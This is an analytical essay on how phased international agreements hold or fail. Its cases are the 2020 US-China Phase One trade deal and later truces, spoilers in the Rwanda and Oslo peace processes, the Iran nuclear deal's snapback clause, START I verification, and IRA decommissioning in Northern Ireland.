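Inspection could also have started with less than a full accounting. The US-Soviet START treaty and the 2015 Iran nuclear deal both brought in inspectors early. In North Korea, the IAEA could have measured the fuel rods during canning, years before any reactor building was complete. North Korea would have given up some leverage by revealing its past nuclear activities, so it would probably have wanted something in return. One possibility was a guaranteed supply of oil, which KEDO could deliver much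 sooner than a reactor.

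## Trade deals enforced only by cancelling them

A promise to buy soybeans is far easier to check than a promise not to enrich uranium, because customs officials record every shipment. When China fell behind on purchases it had promised the United States in 2020, both governments could see the gap in the trade figures. But the United States could not penalise China without putting the rest of the agreement at risk.

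### The bargain of January 2020

The United States started a trade war in 2018 over Chinese industrial policies, including state subsidies and pressure on foreign firms to hand over technology. It imposed tariffs of 7.5 to 25 per cent on about $370 billion of Chinese imports, and China retaliated against $110 billion of American trade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 and China* (2025). On 15 January 2020, Trump and China's vice premier, Liu He, signed the Phase One agreement.

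China promised to buy at least $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at its 2017 rate. The increase was to consist of $77.7 billion of manufactured goods, $52.4 billion of energy, $37.9 billion of services and $32 billion of farm products. To comply, China would have had to buy 82 per cent more in 2021 than in 2017. According to the White House transcript of the signing, Trump said his negotiators had agreed on $20 billion of farm sales and he told them to make it $50 billion, over their objection that American farmers could not produce that much.

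China also made regulatory promises with no end date. It would protect trade secrets, stop forcing foreign firms to transfer technology, and open its markets further to American food and financial companies. The negotiators left subsidies and most other industrial policies for a second phase.

The United States gave up little in return. It halved a 15 per cent tariff on one group of goods and shelved a planned tariff on another, but kept a 25 per cent tariff on about $250 billion of imports. Trump said he was leaving tariffs on "because otherwise we have no cards to negotiate with", and that they would all come off once the two governments finished phase two. The agreement's only sentence about later talks said that the parties would agree on their timing. Phase two therefore had no trigger, and the tariffs would, in effect, stay by default.

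### A dispute procedure without a judge

Trump also praised the deal's "total and full enforceability". A government with a complaint first took it to the other government's dispute office. If officials had not settled it within 45 days, the complaint could go to the US Trade Representative and the Chinese vice premier, who had to meet within 30 days. If they could not settle it either, the complaining government could suspend one of its own obligations or impose a proportionate penalty, such as a tariff. The other government could not retaliate if it thought the penalty was in good faith. If it thought otherwise, its only remedy was to withdraw from the agreement, on 60 days' notice.

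The International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The U.S.-China Trade Deal Dispute Chapter* (2020) pointed out that no neutral body would rule on disputes. Each government would judge the other, so the procedure added little to what the United States could already do.

It was also a poor tool for enforcing the purchase targets. If the United States had imposed a new tariff over missed purchases, China could have called it bad faith and left the deal, dropping its regulatory promises too. The existing tariffs gave China no incentive to meet the targets. They were already in force, and Trump had reserved their removal for phase two, so China would face them either way.

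### Counting the purchases

Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, tracked China's purchases throughout. He compared US Commerce Department export figures for the goods and services the deal covered with the 2017 level plus the promised increase. That target came to $502.4 billion over the two years. China bought $288.8 billion, or 57 per cent, according to The Jakarta Post (2022).

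That percentage makes the result look better than it was. China would have reached 60 per cent just by repeating its 2017 purchases each year, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion. *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), a notice from the Office of the US Trade Representative, started from a higher total of $535 billion and found a shortfall of $217 billion. By that count China reached 59 per cent, less than the 63 per cent it would have reached by repeating its 2017 purchases.

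Mullen reports in *US-China trade deal a ‘historic failure’* that farm products did best, reaching 83 per cent of the commitment. Soybeans, however, fell more than 30 per cent short.

The pandemic began to disrupt trade within weeks of the signing, and Bown wrote that it "undermined any chance of success". It hit tourism and business travel especially hard, but services made up only 19 per cent of the promised increase, and Bown noted that China's imports of goods mostly escaped the worldwide collapse. In October, Bown told Fortune (2020) that the $200 billion target had been "a bit too aspirational" from the beginning. The agreement required the parties to consult if an unforeseeable event caused delays, but it had no rule for lowering the targets.

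The trade war was another cause of the missed targets. Lobosco reports in *China misses trade targets it promised to Trump* that 18 months of rising tariffs had damaged American exporters' relationships with Chinese buyers, and that the remaining tariffs kept American goods expensive. The Congressional Research Service adds that China was deliberately finding other suppliers of food and energy. According to FreightWaves' *Grading Trump's China trade deal*, Bown estimated that US exports to China would probably have been 19 per cent higher if neither the trade war nor the deal had happened.

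The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh (2022) welcomed the shortfall, arguing that China could have met the targets only by directing purchases through the opaque, non-market methods that American firms had long complained about. The purchase targets therefore worked against the regulatory promises in the same document.

### The regulatory promises

China's record on regulation is more mixed and much harder to measure. It licensed a few American financial firms but still required foreign companies to form joint ventures in its credit card market. It also accepted a ban on forced technology transfer, a practice it had always denied, and it could do so without admitting anything. Outsiders would struggle to prove a breach because officials can apply pressure informally.

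Each government has since declared the other in breach. China's State Council Information Office (2025) maintained in a white paper that China had "scrupulously honored" the agreement and the United States had not. In October 2025 the Trade Representative opened an investigation into China's apparent failure to keep its promises on intellectual property, technology transfer, agriculture and finance, as well as purchases. The United States acted under a domestic trade law, and the law firm Baker Botts (2025) noted that the announcement did not mention the agreement's own dispute procedure.

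### Why no Phase Two followed

When the deal was signed, former US trade negotiator Wendy Cutler considered the prospects for a timely second phase "remote", according to PBS, because the remaining demands would require major changes to China's state-dominated economy. In July 2020 Trump said the pandemic had severely damaged relations with China and that he was not thinking about phase two.

Joe Biden, who became president in 2021, kept the tariffs. In January 2022 he said he would like to lift some of them but could not, because China was not meeting its purchase commitments. Trump had kept the tariffs so he could offer to remove them in phase two, but they now penalized China for falling short on phase one, which put their removal further off.

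The pandemic and the change of president explain at most part of why phase two never came. The tariffs stayed for years, and Biden raised some of them in 2024, yet China did not give up its industrial policies to get them removed. Those policies remain largely intact, according to Legis1, a congressional news service. Removing the tariffs was probably never worth as much to China as keeping the policies.

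### From Geneva to Busan

Trump returned to office in 2025 and raised tariffs again, and China matched most of the increases. In April the average US tariff on Chinese goods reached 164 per cent and the average Chinese tariff on American goods 146 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). At talks in Geneva in May, each government cut its new tariffs by 115 percentage points, cancelling 91 points and suspending the other 24 for 90 days. In August they extended the suspension until 10 November 2025.

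The truce nearly collapsed before that deadline. In late September the United States extended its export controls to subsidiaries of the Chinese companies it had already restricted. In October China announced broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan and agreed to a one-year truce. The table shows the main measures they suspended. The Chinese column draws on Reuters' *China Extends US Trade Truce by Two Months* (2026).

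| Measure | Suspended by the United States | Suspended by China |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs | 24 percentage points | 24 percentage points |
| Export controls | Rule covering subsidiaries of restricted companies | New controls on certain critical minerals and related technology |
| Shipping | Port fees on Chinese ships | Port fees on US-linked ships |
| Companies | None | Restrictions on some American firms |

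The United States also cut a separate tariff imposed over fentanyl from 20 per cent to 10. China promised to buy 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year from 2026 to 2028.

On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency powers to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, *U.S.-China Tariff Actions Since 2018*, 2026). The suspended 24 points of US tariffs rested on those powers, so the United States could no longer threaten to restore them, while China could still threaten to restore its own. The Trump administration has been preparing replacements under other laws. According to CSIS's *Section 301 Tariffs and China*, China expects a replacement tariff of no more than 7.5 per cent because of an apparent understanding between Trump and Xi at Busan.

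### The extension to January 2027

The United States and China extended the Busan truce from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. When China confirmed the extension, its tariff commission said it would monitor American plans for new tariffs and adjust its countermeasures "as appropriate".

The governments are also negotiating a smaller deal within the truce. Each would cut tariffs on about $30 billion of the other's goods, with no new purchase commitments. China's list covers 1,619 categories of American products, including beef, corn and wheat, and the US list covers 77, such as toys and holiday decorations, according to Yicai Global's *[CIIE] China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). The tariff deal was still unfinished on 20 November, after Trump and Xi met again at a summit in Shenzhen. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed the unfinished deal among the threats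 to the truce, along with new US curbs on AI chips.

China was behind on other farm goods, but Bessent said in September that it was on track to buy its 25 million tonnes of soybeans, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*. The soybean pledge is easier to keep than the 2020 targets were because it is below the roughly 32 million tonnes of American soybeans that China bought in 2017. Total farm trade between the two countries still fell in the first nine months of 2026, but by 8.1 per cent, compared with 26 per cent a year earlier.

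### What short terms change

Under the truce, unlike under Phase One, each government is holding back penalties that it recently used or was about to use. Both sides know that American tariffs above 100 per cent would hurt Chinese exporters and that a shortage of rare earths would hurt American manufacturers. This helps explain why the two governments have renewed the truce each time.

But ending the truce is too severe a penalty for small breaches. If the United States ended it because China had bought too little beef, it could lose access to minerals that matter far more. So Bessent announced the extension despite the missing farm purchases. As in 2020, a party can punish a minor breach only by risking the whole arrangement.

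Short terms also discourage investment. Suppose an American company could build a grain terminal for $30 million, which would earn $10 million a year while Chinese tariffs stay low and nothing afterwards. The company would need three years of low tariffs to break even. If the governments renew the truce every two months, with a 90 per cent chance each time, it will last 20 months on average. For it to last three years on average, each renewal would need about a 94 per cent chance. With one-year terms and a 90 per cent chance of renewal, the truce would last ten years on average. This comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage of short terms, since less can go wrong in two months than in a year, but every extra deadline is another chance for talks to fail.

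China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) said the extension gave businesses important but "short-lived" clarity. American farm groups want a more durable agreement, according to JC Post's *U.S., China extend trade truce* (2026). A two-month truce is long enough to sell a crop already in storage. At a Shanghai trade fair in November, one American company signed contracts worth about $600 million for sorghum and wheat. But Chisik's model of tariff cuts, described earlier, relies on companies making long-term investments that a breach would ruin. If companies put off those investments, each renewal leaves the governments with little more to lose than before.

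Deadlines also encourage governments to create new things to bargain with. The American rule on subsidiaries, the Chinese mineral controls and both countries' port fees were announced or came into force in the months before the Busan meeting. Trump and Xi then made much of their concessions by suspending these measures. The governments may have had other reasons for the measures, but both benefited from having something new to give up. In November 2026 China's commerce ministry again linked a concession to a further demand, saying it was open to buying more American farm goods if the tariff cuts went ahead.

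### Failure or stable arrangement

The truce has done little to bring about a settlement. The governments have not resolved the dispute over industrial policy that began in 2018, and in July 2026 the average US tariff on Chinese goods was still 36.5 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent in 2017. The truce has been better at preventing another trade war. Tariffs have stayed far below their peak of April 2025, and neither government has let the truce lapse. Phase One also stopped a tariff war, but it then left the tariffs in place for years and set no date for reconsidering them, whereas the truce at least requires the two governments to keep talking.

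Extending the agreement is reasonable while both sides would lose about equally if it ended. That may not last, because both governments are using the time to become less dependent on each other. China is buying more of its food elsewhere, and the United States is paying for new mines and processing plants to replace Chinese minerals. If one succeeds much sooner, it will have less reason to agree to the next extension.

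## Opponents of the deal and changes of government

A deal can also fail because of people who never agreed to it. A long interim period gives opponents more time to attack the agreement and makes a change of leader more likely. If opponents have a 3 per cent chance each month of wrecking a deal, they have an 11 per cent chance of doing so within four months and an 84 per cent chance within five years. Elections are easier to foresee, since any phase longer than a government's term will include at least one.

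In Rwanda, a delay of a few months gave opponents of a peace deal enough time to wreck it. In August 1993 President Juvénal Habyarimana signed the Arusha accords with a mostly Tutsi rebel force. The accords gave no share of power to the CDR, an extremist party from the Hutu majority, and the signatories hoped that UN peacekeepers would contain it. The peacekeepers did not fully deploy until February 1994. By then, as Stedman recounts, a coup attempt in neighbouring Burundi had killed that country's Hutu president and strengthened Rwanda's extremists, and the UN commander had reported that militias were training for genocide. The genocide began in April and killed more than 800,000 people.

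### Types of spoiler and their remedies

Stedman classifies spoilers by what they want and how far costs and risks can change their aims.

| Type | Aim | Stedman's remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | A fixed demand, such as security or a share of power | Meet the demand, if the other parties can accept it | The UN met costly demands from RENAMO in Mozambique, and RENAMO kept the peace |
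| Greedy | More when the costs and risks are low, less when they are high | Set rules of conduct, then reward or punish by them | Mediators kept offering UNITA concessions in Angola, and the war resumed |
| Total | All power, whatever the cost | Defeat it, or go ahead without it | Cambodia held its 1993 election without the Khmer Rouge, which grew weaker |

Stedman calls going ahead without a spoiler the "departing train" strategy. Mediators set a date for the next step, such as an election, and hold to it whether or not the spoiler takes part. They may also need to cut off the spoiler's money and weapons and move peacekeepers to protect the parties that comply. A report by the International Peace Institute found no case of a successful peace agreement in a country with valuable, easily sold goods such as gems or timber. Spoilers who can sell such goods can afford to wait out a long interim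 period.

A threat meant to enforce a deal can encourage its opponents. When Habyarimana stalled on forming the new government, the UN threatened to withdraw its peacekeepers. This put pressure on Habyarimana but encouraged the CDR, which wanted the peacekeepers gone.

Choosing a remedy is difficult because different types of spoiler can behave alike. UNITA's slow demobilisation, for example, was consistent with either fear or ambition. Analysts could not agree on whether Habyarimana shared the extremists' aims or feared that they would kill him if he carried out the accords. Stedman drew the evidence from five cases in four countries and called the findings provisional. The types are also easier to assign once the outcome is known. Even so, they help correct the view that armed groups break agreements only out of fear, which would make outside guarantees the remedy in every case.

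A change of leader can also turn a spoiler into a partner. Stedman notes that Zimbabwe's war could be settled only after Abel Muzorewa replaced Ian Smith as prime minister. A long interim period therefore gives some opponents time to be replaced, though nobody can schedule that.

### Unwilling or unable

An attack can break up an agreement even if it does little damage. *Sabotaging the Peace* (Kydd and Walter, 2002) explains how with a game-theoretic model. A government has made a deal with moderates on the other side but doesn't know whether they mean to keep it. Extremists who oppose the deal attack. The government cannot see how hard the moderates tried to prevent this, so it has to judge them largely by the fact that an attack happened. The moderates may have been unable to stop it, but if they were unwilling, they will probably break other promises too.

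Surprisingly, attacks do more harm when the moderates are strong. Suppose the smugglers' militia wants to shell the lorries, and Upland thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that Lowland's government is sincere. An insincere government would make little effort to stop the militia, so an attack would get through 90 per cent of the time. The table shows what Upland would believe afterwards if Lowland were strong or weak.

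| Lowland's government | Chance of an attack if it is sincere | Upland's confidence after an attack | Upland's confidence if there is no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 per cent | 34 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Weak | 80 per cent | 67 per cent | 82 per cent |

When a government is strong, an attack suggests that it didn't try to stop the militia, because a sincere attempt would usually have succeeded. Upland learns little from an attack when the government is weak, since it would probably have failed even if it had tried. This does not make weak partners preferable, because a government that can't control a militia may be unable to deliver much else.

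In *The Strategies of Terrorism*, Kydd and Walter recommend outside monitoring and, preferably, outside enforcement. Monitors who can report on arrests and raids let one side judge the other by its efforts as well as its results. In the example, a credible report that Lowland's army had fought the militia all night would repair much of the damage.

### Evidence on attacks and failed agreements

Kydd and Walter also compared 14 peace agreements from civil wars between 1988 and 1998. Where terrorist violence occurred, the parties put 25 per cent of agreements into effect, compared with 60 per cent where it did not. With 14 agreements, those percentages must mean one of four and six of ten. If attacks made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 28 per cent of the time. If the parties had put one more of the four into effect, the rates would have been 50 and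 60 per cent. Extremists may also choose to attack agreements that are already in trouble. The comparison is consistent with the model but is weak evidence for it.

In later work covering more wars, Joseph Young and Michael Findley found that terrorism by fringe groups during civil wars can derail peace processes, and that attacks after a lull in violence often lead to renewed war, according to American University (2016). In *Terrorism, Spoilers, and the Barriers to Resolving Civil Wars*, Young applied this work to Syria and suggested that attacks on a ceasefire there might do less harm because few people thought anyone could prevent them.

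Reiter (2016) is less pessimistic, arguing in *Fighting over Peace* that spoilers threaten a peace only under specific conditions and that their attacks often expose flaws in an agreement and push the parties to recommit to it. The Good Friday Agreement in Northern Ireland, for example, survived a severe attack. In August 1998, four months after the agreement, a republican splinter group killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh. Sinn Féin, the party linked to the main republican armed group, condemned the bombing, and the parties kept to the agreement.

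### Five years for the opponents of Oslo

Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization signed the first Oslo accord in September 1993. It provided for Palestinian self-rule during an interim period of up to five years, which began in May 1994. Talks on Jerusalem, refugees, Israeli settlements, security and borders were to start by the beginning of the third year. The two sides hoped that working together would build enough trust to settle these issues, but the interim period also gave opponents of the deal up to five years to destroy it.

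Both sides had such opponents. In February 1994 an Israeli settler, Baruch Goldstein, shot dead 29 Palestinians at prayer in Hebron. Hamas, which rejected the accords, began suicide bombings inside Israel that April. Even so, a second accord in September 1995 extended self-rule to the main Palestinian towns of the West Bank. On 4 November an Israeli extremist, Yigal Amir, murdered Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin to stop the accords.

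Yasser Arafat won the Palestinian presidency by a landslide in January 1996. Between 25 February and 4 March, four suicide bombings killed about 60 people in Israel. Rabin's successor, Shimon Peres, suspended talks and postponed a withdrawal from Hebron. Peres had been well ahead in the polls after Rabin's murder, but on 29 May he lost to Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of Oslo, by about one percentage point. Talks on the hardest issues opened on schedule three weeks before the vote and then lapsed.

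Kydd and Walter argue that the 1996 bombings were so effective because Arafat's victory had made him look strong, so Israelis concluded that he could suppress Hamas but was choosing not to. They also say that Hamas stepped up its attacks before the 1996 and 2001 elections to help the hard-line Likud party, which Netanyahu led in 1996. Hamas said the 1996 bombings were revenge for Israel's killing of its chief bomb-maker that January. Such deadly bombings so close to an election might also have hurt Peres even if Arafat had looked weak. The Washington Institute describes a simpler mechanism, in which attacks reduce a leader's public support until the leader can't or won't keep negotiating.

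The change of government slowed the process but did not end it. Netanyahu completed most of the Hebron withdrawal in January 1997 and, in the Wye memorandum of October 1998, agreed to hand over another 13 per cent of the West Bank. He suspended the withdrawals after the first stage, and his coalition soon collapsed. The five-year interim period ended in May 1999 without a settlement. Leaders did not negotiate seriously over Jerusalem and refugees until the Camp David summit of July 2000, which failed. A Palestinian uprising began that September.

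### Whether extremists were the main cause

Many writers reject the view that extremists destroyed an otherwise sound agreement. Eric Budd's *Conflicted Are the Peacemakers* mainly blames the imbalance of power, the vague text and the moderates' own ambivalence, according to a review published by LSE. A study for USIP, an American peace institute, says the usual explanations, including Palestinian failure to stop terrorism, are partial. It argues that unstated assumptions about the conflict led to policies that deepened it, and extremists gradually drove out moderates as a result.

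Both sides also performed badly during the interim period. The first accord left settlements to the final talks and did not expressly freeze building, and Palestinians saw settlers moving onto land that was still under negotiation. The number of Israeli settlers in the West Bank, excluding East Jerusalem, grew from about 110,000 in 1993 to about 190,000 in 2000. Israeli closures also kept many Palestinians from their jobs. Arafat's administration was corrupt and cracked down on armed groups inconsistently, and Israelis saw that self-rule had not brought them safety.

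Kydd and Walter's reasoning suggests that such conduct could do more harm than an attack. Moderates can say they were unable to prevent a bombing, but a government can't say that about new settlement houses it approved, so the building is clearer evidence of its intentions. Attacks and poor performance also reinforced each other, since Israel imposed many closures in response to bombings, and the closures made the accords less popular among Palestinians.

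The bombings probably had their greatest effect on the 1996 election, which was so close that many things could have decided it. They explain less about the failure at Camp David, where a different Israeli government wanted a final deal but could not reach one. A shorter interim period would have left less time for extremist attacks and settlement building, but it would not have resolved who should govern Jerusalem.

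### The Iran deal outlasts the government that signed it

In a democracy, opponents of an agreement can use institutions, courts and the media instead of violence, as INSS's *Obstructing the Spoilers of Peace* points out. They can also win an election, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran shows what may happen to an agreement when they do.

Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, and keep a stockpile of no more than 300 kilograms. Other steps were due over a decade.

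| Date | Step due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Sanctions relief, once the IAEA confirmed Iran's first cuts | Carried out |
| October 2020 | UN arms embargo ends | Ended on time |
| October 2023 | UN missile restrictions end; the US government seeks repeal of sanctions laws; Iran seeks ratification of stricter inspections | UN restrictions ended; neither government took the other steps |
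| October 2025 | UN resolution behind the deal expires | Sanctions had returned in September |

Donald Trump campaigned against the deal and withdrew the United States from it on 8 May 2018. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. The IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping its nuclear commitments, but verification could not keep the United States in the deal because Trump objected to its terms whether or not Iran complied with them.

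The United States could easily undo its side of the deal. President Barack Obama had not submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, and Congress had not repealed its sanctions. The president had to keep signing waivers to suspend them, and they would return by default if he stopped. Repeal was not due until 2023, after two more presidential elections. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

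Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, while the European governments tried and largely failed to make up for its lost trade. From May 2019 it announced a new breach about every 60 days. It exceeded the limit on its stockpile, then the one on enrichment, and later resumed enrichment at its underground Fordow plant. Iran called these steps a lawful and reversible response to the American withdrawal, but the Europeans disagreed that the deal permitted them. In 2021 Iran began enriching to 60 per cent.

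President Joe Biden tried to revive the deal in 2021, but Iran wanted a guarantee that the next president would not leave again, which Biden could not give. The Iranian government that had negotiated the deal left office that August, and the talks stalled in 2022. The new American administration that inherited the Agreed Framework with North Korea had also disliked it, but in that case there was evidence of a serious breach.

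### How snapback worked

A snapback clause automatically restores suspended penalties after a breach. Normally, any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can veto sanctions, so Russia or China could have protected Iran after a breach. Under Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, if a participant complained of "significant non-performance", the old sanctions would return unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution, and no member could veto their return.

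The United States tried to use this power in August 2020. Most of the Council's members replied that the United States was no longer a participant because it had left the deal, and the attempt failed. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power was due to expire. They had offered to postpone snapback for up to six months if Iran restored inspections, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief won only four of the Council's 15 votes. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

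The procedure worked as its drafters had intended, but it didn't protect Iran against an American breach. Iran could complain or reduce its own compliance, but the sanctions that hurt it most after 2018 were American, and the UN did not control them. Snapback also couldn't undo what Iran had learned about enrichment or remove the uranium it had made. By June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Snapback couldn't make countries enforce the restored UN sanctions either, and Russia and China called the return of those sanctions legally void.

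Snapback, like ending the US-China trade truce, was too severe a penalty for small breaches, so the Europeans did not use it against Iran's modest early steps in 2019. But it was due to expire in October 2025, which pushed them to use the threat before then, even though inspectors had lost access to the bombed sites and Iran was unlikely to make concessions soon after a war.

### Fitting phases around elections

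The safest course is to finish a phase before the next election. Negotiators who cannot do that must choose whether the vote comes early or late in the schedule. In the four-step exchange described earlier, with two months between steps, each party would keep delivering if it valued the relationship afterwards at 16.6 or more. Suppose an election has a 40 per cent chance of producing a government that ends the deal. If the vote comes after the last delivery but before the relationship begins, the relationship must be worth 27.7. If the vote comes between the first two deliveries, 16.6 is still enough, because each party has enough to gain from the later steps to risk the first. But there is a 40 per cent chance that three-quarters of the exchange never happens. A late election is therefore better for parties that expect a valuable relationship, while parties that expect little from it may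 need an early election.

Steps that bind a successor, such as repealing a law or ratifying a treaty, are best taken before the election if the government has the votes. The Obama administration did not have them in 2015, when majorities in both houses of Congress opposed the Iran deal. A government without the votes can promise less and make the other side's early deliveries easier to reverse. It can also consult the opposition, whose objections may show which terms a successor would keep.

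The months just before an election are a bad time for a risky step. Peres had to decide on the Hebron withdrawal within weeks of the bombings and less than three months before the vote. A fixed schedule lets opponents work out when an attack would do the most damage, so a withdrawal may be safer soon after an election than shortly before one. Parliamentary governments can fall at any time, however, so planners can't always know when the next election will be.

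Some inspections, like those planned for North Korea, take nearly a full American presidential term. The parties can divide the work so that inspectors report on part of it every year. A new government would then inherit completed findings, and if it wanted to abandon the deal, it would have to explain why it was leaving one that was working.

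## Terms that carried agreements from one phase to the next

Some agreements survive worse shocks than an election. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, on 31 July 1991. The Soviet Union had broken up by the end of that year, but the last cuts were still complete by their deadline of 5 December 2001. In Northern Ireland, the main republican armed group gave up its weapons more than five years late, but without going back to war. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments phased out the main chemicals destroying the ozone layer, and rich countries did so sooner than they had first promised.

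### START I: inspection before the cuts

START I set three ceilings, due three, five and seven years after it entered into force. The table combines the treaty's text, in the US State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, with force levels from the department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001). The final figures for former Soviet forces are American projections. Russia's count, which the Acronym Institute published, differed from these by no more than four launchers and two warheads.

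| | Deployed missiles and bombers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| United States, December 1994 | 1,838 | 8,824 |
| Former Soviet states, December 1994 | 1,956 | 9,568 |
| Ceiling from December 1997 | 2,100 | 9,150 |
| Ceiling from December 1999 | 1,900 | 7,950 |
| Ceiling from December 2001 | 1,600 | 6,000 |
| United States, December 2001 | 1,238 | 5,949 |
| Former Soviet states, December 2001 | 1,140 | 5,520 |

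Each phase began on a set date, so neither side could block it by refusing to talk. Each ceiling also applied from its date "and thereafter", so the earlier ceiling would still bind if a later cut ran late. The treaty lasted 15 years, and a party that wanted to leave sooner had to give six months' notice and explain what extraordinary events had forced it to withdraw.

The Soviet collapse left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. All four agreed in May 1992 to join the START I treaty, but it took effect only in December 1994, once Ukraine had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. Because the deadlines ran from entry into force, the three-year delay postponed them all without putting any party in breach. The United States began removing one type of missile in July 1992, without waiting for the treaty to take effect, according to *START-1*,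 a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists.

Inspectors then checked the starting point. From 1 March 1995 they had 120 days to visit 65 sites in the former Soviet Union and 36 in the United States, without announcing their destinations in advance. In the US Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1995), Brigadier General Gregory Govan, who ran the American inspection agency, compared this to auditing a bank account before recording later deposits and withdrawals. The inspections ended more than two years before the first ceiling applied. In North Korea, by contrast, full inspection was not due until the reactor project was well advanced.

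Disputes went to a standing commission, which had started work before the treaty was in force. Inspectors only recorded what they saw, and their governments decided whether to complain. One dispute concerned the SS-25, a Russian mobile missile that counted as carrying a single warhead. Russia put a cover over the front of the missile during inspections, so inspectors could not see directly how many warheads were under it. In February 2006 Russia demonstrated the cover at a missile base, and both sides signed a record of its measurements. Under a procedure in the US Department of Defense's *JCIC Coordinated Plenary Statement on Reentry Vehicle Inspections of SS-25 ICBMs* (2007), inspectors would measure and seal the cover at each visit, and accept it if their average measurements were within 5 per cent of the recorded ones. The procedure confirmed the number of warheads only indirectly, but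 it let Russia keep its design secret.

Like the dispute offices in the US-China Phase One deal, the commission could not rule against anyone. In 1998 Russia complained there that the United States was blocking full inspection of its Trident II missiles and destroying MX missiles improperly. Russian press reports described these complaints as accusations of treaty violations, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I Cuts on Track; U.S. Violations Charged*. Those reports seem to conflict with a later statement by the American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, in The Moscow Times' *U.S. Says START Spats Didn't Include Cheating* (2010), that neither side had ever accused the other of a violation. Both sides kept cutting their arsenals while they argued. Some issues were still open when the treaty expired in December 2009, and the governments have kept the details confidential.

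START I also survived the failure of its successor, START II, which was signed in January 1993 and would have lowered the ceiling to 3,500 warheads. Russia's parliament approved START II on condition that the US Senate ratify related agreements on missile defence, according to NTI. The Senate never did, the United States left the treaty that restricted missile defences, and Russia abandoned START II in June 2002. START I's ceilings and inspections continued for another seven years.

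START I was easier to complete because neither side had to destroy the warheads it took off its missiles. Bleek, in *U.S., Russia Complete START I Reductions*, put the resulting American reserve at more than 5,000 warheads, including short-range ones, and the Russian stockpile at more than 13,000. Ukraine gave up more, and its case shows that an agreement can leave one party exposed even after every phase is complete. It had sent all its warheads to Russia by 1996, partly in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia broke those assurances in 2014.

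### Northern Ireland: surviving a missed deadline

The Irish Republican Army (IRA) had fought for decades to end British rule in Northern Ireland. In the Good Friday Agreement of April 1998, the political parties promised to use their influence to get all armed groups to disarm within two years of the referendums held on 22 May. The agreement also created an elected Assembly and an Executive in which unionists, who want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, would share power with Irish nationalists. It did not make disarmament a condition of sharing power, or the reverse. Unionists refused to govern with Sinn Féin while its ally, the IRA, kept its weapons, and republicans replied that they had never agreed to disarm first.

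The Executive therefore took office only in December 1999, after the IRA had agreed to appoint a representative to talk to the Independent International Commission on Decommissioning. By then, about 18 of the 24 months allowed for decommissioning had passed. As the deadline approached, Irish prime minister Bertie Ahern warned that republicans would say others had used up their time, according to Bushe's *Ahern says arms disposal delays likely*.

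On 11 February 2000 Peter Mandelson, the British minister responsible, suspended the Assembly and Executive because the commission could not say whether the IRA would disarm. He argued that the Executive would otherwise have collapsed and been much harder to revive, according to The Irish Times' *Review will be short and focus on arms issue only, says Mandelson*. The IRA (2000) blamed unionists and the British government for the impasse, accused Mandelson of restoring a "unionist veto", and broke off contact with the commission. The commission's second report, made public three hours after the first, had been more hopeful about the IRA's intentions.

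On 5 May, before the deadline passed, the British and Irish Governments (2000) set a new target of June 2001 and offered to restore the Assembly and Executive. The next day the IRA pledged to put its arms "completely and verifiably" beyond use and, as a first step, to open some of its dumps to outside inspectors. The Executive was back at work by the end of the month.

The inspectors were Martti Ahtisaari, a former president of Finland, and Cyril Ramaphosa, who had helped negotiate the end of apartheid in South Africa. In their *Report on the First Inspection of IRA Weapons Dumps* (2000), they said they had made sure nobody could use the weapons without the inspectors noticing. The IRA still had its arms but had given up the ability to use the inspected ones secretly. David Trimble, the unionist who led the Executive, accepted the inspections as a way to build confidence but insisted that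 the dumps were "not the permanent solution", according to The Irish Times.

The second target was missed too. Trimble resigned on 1 July 2001, and by law the Assembly had six weeks to fill his post before new elections were required. On 6 August the commission reported that it had agreed with the IRA on a method of disposal, according to The Independent's *The commission's statement*, but the Assembly still had not filled the post. The British government suspended the Assembly for one day in August and again for one day in September, restarting the six weeks each time. On 23 October, within this extra time, the commission announced that it had witnessed the first disposal. By then the attacks of 11 September and the arrest of three Irish republicans in Colombia had greatly increased American pressure on the IRA.

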